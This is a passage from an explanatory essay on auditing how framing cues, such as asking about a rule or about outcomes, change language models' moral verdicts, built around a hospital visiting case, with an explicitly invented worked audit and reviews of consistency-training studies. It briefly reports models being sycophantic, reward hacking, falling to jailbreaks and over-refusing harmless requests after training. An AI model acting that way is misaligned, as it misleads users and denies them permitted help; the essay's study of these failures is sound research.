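In the usual version of the ward case, the daughter stays outside unless the nurse acts. A refusal may therefore reflect a preference for doing nothing rather than respect for the rule.

*OMIT the Action* tests for this preference by reversing what happens by default. In one pair of prompts, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured in the road. In the first version, a friend will kill it painlessly only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend is about to kill it and will stop only if the driver objects. Asked whether the driver should speak up, a model gives consistent advice if it says "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. If it says "no" in both, its advice leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and die in the second.

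Across 218 pairs, the share with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini answered "yes" to both questions in another 23% of pairs, so the 6% figure understates its inconsistency. The researchers had selected scenarios on which five simulated philosophers disagreed. The share of double "no" answers averaged about 30% across models on these scenarios, compared with 17% on a random sample from the same pool.

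"No" means inaction in both versions, so the measure can't distinguish a preference for inaction from the pull toward the word "no" that Huang describes. Asking the model to state its decision in free text would help tell the two apart.

A mirrored ward prompt could say that the daughter has already slipped in and is sitting beside her father, and ask whether the nurse should make her leave. If a model given the rule prompt answers that the nurse should keep her out in the usual version but let her stay in the mirrored one, it may be favoring the status quo rather than applying the rule. The two versions are not quite equivalent, because pulling a woman away from her father's bed is arguably worse than stopping her at the door.

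### Longer prompts and assumed facts

Rerunning identical prompts can set too low a baseline for noise, because paraphrasing a prompt can also change the answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the 14.9% alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

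The researchers also tested changes of gender and style in questions about what care patients needed. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded the noise from rerunning the prompt, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase that edited about as much text. On one of the questions, the flip rate rose from 6% when paraphrases changed 5% of the text to 14% when they changed 60%.

A paraphrase baseline can also be too strict, because some paraphrases slightly alter the meaning and so make a real effect harder to detect. The direction of the changes can still reveal an effect, since a paraphrase that preserves meaning shouldn't consistently push answers one way. In a test with short biographies, swapping the person's gender changed Qwen3-32B's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But swapping a biography to female consistently lowered the odds that the model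 would call the person a professor rather than a nurse, by about 40%.

A cue can also change a model's assumptions about the facts. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and varied only the price of a product. When they had the model fill in missing details, it gave a higher past price and more expensive competing products when the product's price was higher. As the price increased, the model's simulated purchases rose and then fell, whereas real shoppers' purchases only fell.

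An outcome question might likewise make a model assume that the father is closer to death or that the ward has fewer patients. An auditor can check by asking the model, in separate runs with each wording, how long the father has to live and how many people share his room. If the answers differ, these assumptions may explain part of the change in verdicts. Stating the facts in every prompt should remove the difference, although Gui and Toubia found that models can give extra details unnatural weight. They recommend telling the model what the experiment varies, which may suit a simulation of shoppers but would spoil an audit of switching, because a nurse's prompt would never mention the alternative wording.

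### Whether the model notices the same things

A cue could change a verdict by making the model overlook a consideration or weigh the same considerations differently. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* describes a method that can help distinguish these. The researchers asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added material that shouldn't matter, such as an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat, and asked again.

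A separate program converted each feature into numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers matched every feature with the most similar one in the other list and averaged the similarities. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, well above the 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The added material often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about. A much weaker model scored close to the level for unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

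But scoring higher than unrelated cases is a weak test. Two lists about the daughter's visit would both mention the father, the ward and the late hour, so they would probably score well even if only one of them mentioned the rule. A stricter baseline would be two lists that the model wrote for the same unchanged case. The researchers also point out that a model could score perfectly by writing the same generic list every time.

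To test for switching, the auditor could ask for such a list with the rule prompt and again with the outcome prompt, then check by hand whether both lists include the rule and the father's condition. If they do and the verdict still changes, the cue has probably changed how much weight the model gives them.

### A worked audit

All the results in this audit are invented. A hospital collects 200 requests for exceptions to its written rules, including the daughter's late visit. Each request comes with the rule, a past decision and enough detail to judge the effects. The auditor gives the model every request with these endings:

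| Ending | Wording in the daughter's case |
|---|---|
| Neutral, run twice | "Should the nurse let her in?" |
| Filler A | "What is the nurse being asked to decide this evening, and should the nurse let her in?" |
| Filler B | "What choice does the nurse now have to make here, and should the nurse let her in?" |
| Rule | "How do the ward's rule and past practice apply here, and should the nurse let her in?" |
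| Outcome | "What would happen to everyone affected, and should the nurse let her in?" |

The facts and the final question never change. The fillers add about as much text as the cues but mention neither rules nor effects. The model replies in its own words, and a second model records whether the first approved the request. Two people who can't see the ending then label the main reason for the decision. They ignore the answer to the first half of the question, because a model asked how the rule applies will mention the rule there.

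The auditor shuffles all the prompts and runs them within a few hours, since a provider may update a model without changing its name. The reasoning setting should match the one the hospital will use. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers to safety questions worsened steadily as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they looked unaffected until more than three quarters of the advice was harmful.

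The auditor begins by running the daughter's case 100 times with each ending. The model admits her in 68 runs with Filler A, 72 with Filler B, 31 with the rule ending and 83 with the outcome ending. The gap between the two cues is 52 points, and its 95% confidence interval is

0.52 ± 1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69/100 + 0.83 × 0.17/100) = 0.40 to 0.64

The cue clearly matters in this case, but the result is weak evidence about the other 199. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers to a given question from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the same question reduces only the noise in the answers, so an auditor who wants to know about the hospital's requests in general needs to test more of them.

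The next table covers all 200 requests, each run once with every ending. The main figures compare the rule ending with the outcome ending, and those in parentheses compare the two fillers.

| | Verdict stays the same | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Mode stays the same** | 87 (165) | 9 (13) |
| **Mode changes** | 67 (15) | 37 (7) |

The two neutral runs differ on 14 verdicts, a noise floor of 7%. The fillers differ on 20 (10%), and the rule and outcome endings differ on 46 (23%). The fillers' 10% includes the model's general sensitivity to wording as well as noise, so the auditor subtracts that figure from the 23%. This leaves 13 percentage points attributable to the cue.

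With the cue, both the verdict and the mode change in 37 requests, compared with 7 with the fillers, a difference of 30 requests or 15 percentage points. The verdict alone changes no more often with the cue than with the fillers. The cue's most common effect is to change only the reason, which happens in another 67 requests.

Because the same requests appear in both comparisons, the auditor can calculate the confidence interval request by request. A request scores +1 if both verdict and mode changed between the cues but not between the fillers, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 34 requests score +1 and 4 score −1. The average is 30/200 = 0.15, the average of the squared scores is 38/200 = 0.19, and the interval is

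0.15 ± 1.96 × √((0.19 − 0.15²)/200) = 0.09 to 0.21

The cue therefore changes both the reason and the verdict in about 9 to 21% more requests than a neutral rewording does. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons and gives formulas for questions that come in related groups. If the auditor had written five versions of each of 40 requests, treating them as 200 independent cases would make the interval too narrow. Kaplan likewise handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions instead of individual wordings.

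The auditor also counts how many verdicts changed in each direction. Of the 46 verdicts that differ between the cues, 41 are refusals under the rule ending and approvals under the outcome ending, and 5 are the reverse. The 20 changes between the fillers split 11 to 9. Overall, the model approves 38% of requests with the rule ending, 52% with the neutral one and 56% with the outcome ending. Most of the difference between the cues therefore comes from the rule ending, which lowers approval by 14 points from the neutral rate, while the outcome ending raises it by 4.

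The auditor still has to check whether the model responds to relevant facts. For 60 requests, hospital staff agree in advance on a new fact that should lead to a refusal, such as a contagious infection in a visitor whose father shares a room. The model had approved 40 of these 60 requests under the neutral ending. With the new fact added, it refuses 34 of those 40, so it does respond to relevant facts.

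If the excess were 1 point, with an interval from −3 to 5, the auditor should not report that the cue has no effect. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed, which here is about 5 points.

### The same numbers for a different question

All the endings in this audit contain the same unconditional final question. Therefore, unless the model could reasonably learn something new about the case from the wording, at least one verdict is wrong in each of the 46 requests where the two differ, though the audit can't show which.

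The auditor could instead have asked two conditional questions: "Does the rule allow this?" and "Going only by the effects, is it better to allow this?" Staff have judged that the rule and the effects support opposite answers in 90 of the 200 requests, so a model that answered both questions correctly would change its answer in exactly those 90. If it changed only 46 answers, it gave the same answer to both questions in at least 44 requests where the correct answers differ. A flip rate of 23% is therefore too low for these questions, although it is too high for the unconditional one.

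The auditor can avoid mixing the two kinds of question by asking in each conversation for separate verdicts on the rule, on the effects and overall. Half the conversations would start with the rule and half with the effects, and the auditor would compare the overall verdicts between the two halves.

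## Changing the behaviour by instructions and training

Suppose an audit finds that asking about the rule often turns a model's approvals into refusals. The hospital has to decide how the model should behave before it changes the model's instructions or asks the developer to retrain it.

### What should stay the same?

One option is to have the model always apply the written rule or always weigh the effects. Staff would know what kind of reason to expect, and a nurse could no longer change it by rephrasing the question. But a model that only applied the rule would turn the daughter away, along with every other visitor whoever wrote the rule failed to foresee. A model that only weighed effects would probably admit her, but families could no longer rely on the posted hours, and the model would have to guess how lightly the other patients sleep. Its verdicts could still vary, because two runs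 can weigh the same effects differently.

The hospital could instead require the same verdict under every cue and let the reasons vary. Nurses could then no longer get the verdict they want by rewording the question. But a model that refuses every late visitor would also meet this requirement. Taken literally, the requirement would also force the model to give the same answer when asked what to do if only the rule matters and when asked what to do if only the effects matter.

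A third target is a model that gives separate verdicts on the rule and on the effects, plus an overall verdict that stays the same under every cue. This suits a model that advises a nurse, though its answers are longer and she can still quote whichever part she likes. If the model controls the door directly, only the overall verdict determines what happens.

### Asking what the rule is for

Instructions are the easiest thing to change. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to get a model to apply rules less rigidly. They collected 148 short cases about breaking one of three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with a neighbour's property, and no "cannonballing" into a summer camp's pool. More than 900 people had judged such cases. For example, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let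 someone whose flight leaves in three hours skip an airport line.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, almost always sided with the rule when asked directly. In 79% of cases, its explanation quoted the rule without mentioning the special circumstances. The researchers then had it answer questions before deciding: what the rule was for, whether breaking it in this case would defeat that purpose, and what people would gain or lose.

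The model's F1 score, which here rewards getting both permitted and forbidden cases right, rose from 53.9 to 64.5 out of 100. Its accuracy rose much less, from 64.4% to 66.1%, and always answering "no" would have scored 60.8%. These figures imply that the questions removed about 18 of the model's 52 mistaken refusals but added about 16 mistaken permissions. The model allowed many more exceptions without getting much better at choosing them. It also did little better than guessing when asked whether an act fitted the purpose of a rule, a question central to the method.

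On the ward, the questions would direct the model to both the purpose of visiting hours and the daughter's loss, whatever the nurse had asked. That might make the nurse's wording matter less. The 2022 results offer little evidence of this, since the F1 score varied about as much across four paraphrases of the prompt with the questions (±5.3) as without them (±5.5). But those paraphrases didn't point to rules or outcomes, and the model tested is long obsolete.

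### Telling the model to ignore the framing

A more direct instruction is to judge the facts objectively. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took about 24,000 two-option decisions, including moral dilemmas, medical triage and US Supreme Court cases, and rewrote the descriptions to favour certain values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or make one option more vivid.

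Value-laden descriptions had the largest effect. They flipped 36% to 47% of decisions, depending on the model, while ordinary paraphrases flipped 18% to 22%. Vivid wording flipped no more decisions than paraphrasing did. The next table gives the flip rates for all three kinds of framing together.

| Model | No remedy | Told to be objective | The researchers' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
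| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

Telling the models to be objective made all of them less stable, as did asking for reasoning before the decision. If the answers to the original and reframed descriptions were unrelated, they would differ about half the time. Flip rates just above 50% therefore suggest that the instruction to be objective made the two answers largely unrelated, rather than making the models follow the framing more closely.

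The researchers' own method needs no training. A system prompt tells the model to step back from the presentation and let its core values guide it. While the model runs, the method also changes its activations, adding a vector taken from the model's account of its own values and removing the directions that respond most to vividness and time frame. These parts depend on each other. Without the system prompt, changing the time frame flipped 39% of Llama's decisions, compared with 30% with none of the parts in use.

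For Qwen, most of the gain came from reducing flips in which the framing had barely changed the model's preference. Flips in which an option's probability moved by less than 15 percentage points fell from 9.2% to 0.6% of decisions, while those with larger shifts fell only from 23.1% to 20.5%. The method therefore seems better at settling close decisions than at preventing flips when the framing strongly affects the model's preference.

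Some of the flips may also have been reasonable. In one of the paper's examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator would learn different things from each description, though Hwang and colleagues treat them as the same facts.

### Rules and judgement in standing instructions

Developers can also write values into the instructions that a model reads before every task. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested whether it matters if these values are written as rules, outcomes or character traits. Their agent, which used Claude Opus 5, repeatedly improved a program for a contest problem about drawing a polygon. One value statement favoured bold changes and another favoured proven approaches. The rule version of the first included the words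 "You MUST take the bold transformation", while the outcome version stated that a bold transformation "outweighs" a safe one.

The table gives the average final score over ten runs of each version, where higher is better.

| Version | Bold changes | Proven approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 571,927 | 511,544 |
| Rules | 559,659 | 478,644 |
| Outcomes | 561,063 | 524,396 |
| Character | 566,676 | 519,751 |

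For bold changes, the rule and outcome versions scored significantly below the original. But every rewrite was longer than its original, typically about 170 words instead of 135, so length may explain the drop.

Comparing the rule and outcome versions largely avoids this problem, because they are almost equally long. For bold changes, their scores differ by only about 1,400 points, while the two original statements differ by about 60,000. For proven approaches, the rule version scored about 46,000 points lower than the outcome version. That difference could be a real effect, but Liang and colleagues tested each rewrite only against its original. "You MUST" is also a stricter instruction than "outweighs", so the two versions differ in strength as well as in mode. The scores measure how well a program works, so they can't show whether the wording would change a verdict on a case.

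AI companies face a related choice when they write general guidelines for their models. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the one with more authority. A fairly small set of rules cannot be overridden, but developers or users can override a larger set of defaults.

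On the ward, the hospital would act as the developer and the nurse as the user. If the hospital's instructions say that only a doctor can approve late visits, a nurse's question about outcomes shouldn't override them. The hospital therefore chooses the framework, but that choice doesn't always determine the verdict. The wording of the 8 pm rule keeps the daughter out, but a quiet visit may be consistent with the rule's purpose if it exists to let patients sleep. The hospital would still have to state what should happen when the wording and the purpose conflict.

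### Training on the model's own neutral answers

Consistency training aims to make a model respond to a prompt that contains a cue as if the cue weren't there. The trainer gives the model a prompt without the cue and saves its answer, then adds the cue and adjusts the model's parameters to make the saved answer more probable. The trainer repeats this with many prompts. Nobody has to write the target answers, because the model supplies them.

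*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. A typical cue was "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A was wrong. The training made four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic without making them less accurate on ordinary questions. A variant that matches the model's activations instead of its answers worked about equally well. It raised the share of questions on which the smallest model resisted the user's suggestion from 49% to 64%.

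Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, give the general objective as

*L* = E[*d*(*f*(*x*, *τ*₁), *f*(*x*, *τ*₂))]

*x* is the case, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are two ways of presenting it, and *f* is what should match between them, such as the answer or the activations. The function *d* measures the difference between the two values of *f*, and E is the average over cases and presentations. Training minimises *L*. In the ward case, *τ*₁ could be the neutral ending and *τ*₂ the rule or outcome ending.

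The method needs several changes before it suits moral cues. Irpan and colleagues assume that the model already behaves well without the cue. But the model may overlook the rule when given a neutral ward prompt, and training would then teach it to do so even when the nurse asks about the rule. Hospital staff would therefore have to review the model's verdicts on neutral prompts before using them as training targets.

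Borderline cases raise a further choice. Suppose the model says "yes" with probability 0.7 after the neutral ending and 0.3 after the rule ending. If the trainer saves many neutral answers, about 70% of them will be "yes". The usual training loss for the rule ending, where *p* is its probability of "yes", is then

−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

The loss falls from 0.95 at *p* = 0.3 to its minimum of 0.61 at *p* = 0.7. Training to that point removes the effect of the cue, but the model's answers still vary. If the trainer saves only the most common answer, the loss is −ln *p*, which keeps falling as *p* approaches 1. The model would then answer "yes" nearly every time when given the rule ending, and the neutral ending needs the same training or the answers to the two will differ again. Training both this way would treat similar visitors more evenly but hide how close the case was.

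Only the overall verdict should match the neutral answer, because a nurse who asks how the rule applies needs an explanation that the neutral answer may not contain. Matching activations is a worse fit because it would push the model to represent rule questions and outcome questions the same way, and the model has to tell them apart to answer them properly.

Training a model on one kind of cue can also change how it responds to others. Gautam and colleagues found that training against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) also made a model less sycophantic. They also trained models to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected their answers. Training to match answers nearly eliminated the models' displays of frustration, but training to match activations made those displays worse.

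Consistency training also does not reliably make a model better behaved. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven versions of it to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. It generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, but it increased sycophancy. A hospital could therefore end up with a model whose answers no longer depend on the form of the question but depend more on the verdict the nurse seems to want.

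### More decisive and more pliable

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, Google DeepMind researchers rewarded a small Gemma 4 model for good moral arguments, hoping it would also judge better. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that each one, as encoded, left no way to satisfy both duties. They then asked the model to argue each dilemma from five ethical frameworks, including Kantian deontology and utilitarianism.

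For each of the resulting 780 prompts, the model wrote eight answers. It then judged every pair twice, once in each order, and the training rewarded the answers that won, so the model learned from its own judgments of what makes a good argument. On arguments written by people, the model's preferences had mostly matched human ratings when it chose the same argument in both orders.

The training changed the tone of the answers more than the kind of reasoning. Under all five frameworks, "must" and "should" became much more common, while "because" and "even if" became rarer. The Kantian answers even used fewer Kantian terms, down from 21.9 to 18.9 per 1,000 words.

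The researchers then gave the model new moral questions, including advice posts and fables. They also tested the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
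| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Model identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

The trained model's verdicts were steadier but no less dependent on how the user told the story. Its acceptance of the user's framing rose by 2.3 percentage points, or by 4.3 when a larger model scored the same answers. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes its premises from the prompt because that is the most convenient source.

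In Park and colleagues' study, worked examples reduced the effect of "must". Here, they made the model steadier and less sycophantic, but far more willing to accept the user's framing. The model called 32 of 587 fairly clear scenarios irresolvable with the examples, compared with 5 without them.

Training didn't make the model more consistent on every task. When it compared arguments written by people, swapping the order of the arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. A low flip rate on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

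The experiment used one small model and ran each version of the training once, though two variations produced the same general pattern. It didn't compare questions about rules with questions about outcomes. Still, a question that mentions only the rule frames the case, and a model that more readily accepts its user's framing might follow that cue more closely. A hospital that checked only the order of the options would not detect any such effect.

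### Catching a model that ignores too much

Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could teach a model to ignore too much information, and their jailbreak results give some reason to worry. Training cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked dangerous. The researchers expect that adding such requests to the training data would help.

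If every training pair in the ward example differed only in the last sentence and had the same verdict, the model could learn to ignore anything new in that sentence. That would work well for "How do the ward's rule and past practice apply here, and should the nurse let her in?" but would be dangerous for "Given that she has a contagious infection, should the nurse let her in?", because the infection could change the right verdict.

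The auditor can catch this by running the control with changed facts before and after training, with the new facts placed where the cues used to be. Training would seem to have worked if, in the worked audit, it cut the number of verdicts that differ between the rule and outcome endings from 46 to 21, about as many as differed between the fillers.

The auditor then takes 40 requests that the model approves both before and after training, and adds a fact to each that should lead to a refusal. With the added fact, the original model refuses 34 of the 40 and the trained model refuses 21, having lost 15 correct refusals and gained 2. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. The training has almost certainly weakened the model's response to facts that should change its verdict.

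The auditor also needs facts that should turn a refusal into an approval, such as permission from the doctor in charge. Otherwise, a model that had only become stricter would pass. Reporting these results separately from the flip rate helps, because averaging the two could hide a large loss on one behind a gain on the other.

To prevent the problem, the trainer can include pairs in which the last sentence changes the correct verdict, and reserve some kinds of fact for the test. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) applies similar controls in a field where the right answer can be proved. A hospital can't prove which verdict is right, so it would have to rely on its staff's judgement.

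### What users learn from the model

Whether a model is made to favour rules or outcomes may also affect how its users think. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, the participants discussed the same dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued from either deontological or utilitarian principles, and then judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas once more without the model.

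The researchers estimated each person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately by comparing responses to dilemmas in which a harmful act does more good overall with responses to dilemmas in which it doesn't. If someone rejects the harmful act in 50% of the first kind and 90% of the second, their estimated utilitarian inclination is the difference, 0.4. Their estimated deontological inclination is 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83, which is the estimated chance that they reject harm when outcomes don't decide their answer.

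Participants moved toward the principles of the model they had talked to, and their inclination toward the other principles hardly changed. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.53 means a random person from the deontological group has about a 65% chance of scoring higher on deontological inclination than a random person from the other group.

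Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the principles, but the final test reused the dilemmas they had discussed, so some may simply have remembered their earlier conclusions. A second experiment gives the claim more support, because talking to the models also changed how people evaluated social and political policies.

A hospital that made its model always cite rules, or always weigh outcomes, might therefore gradually push all its nurses toward that way of thinking. A model that follows each nurse's wording might instead reinforce the inclination the nurse already has. An answer that gives a verdict under the rule, a verdict based on the effects and an overall verdict would at least show nurses both kinds of reason. It is unclear whether such answers would leave nurses' own inclinations unchanged, because each of the two models in the first experiment gave arguments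 for only one side.
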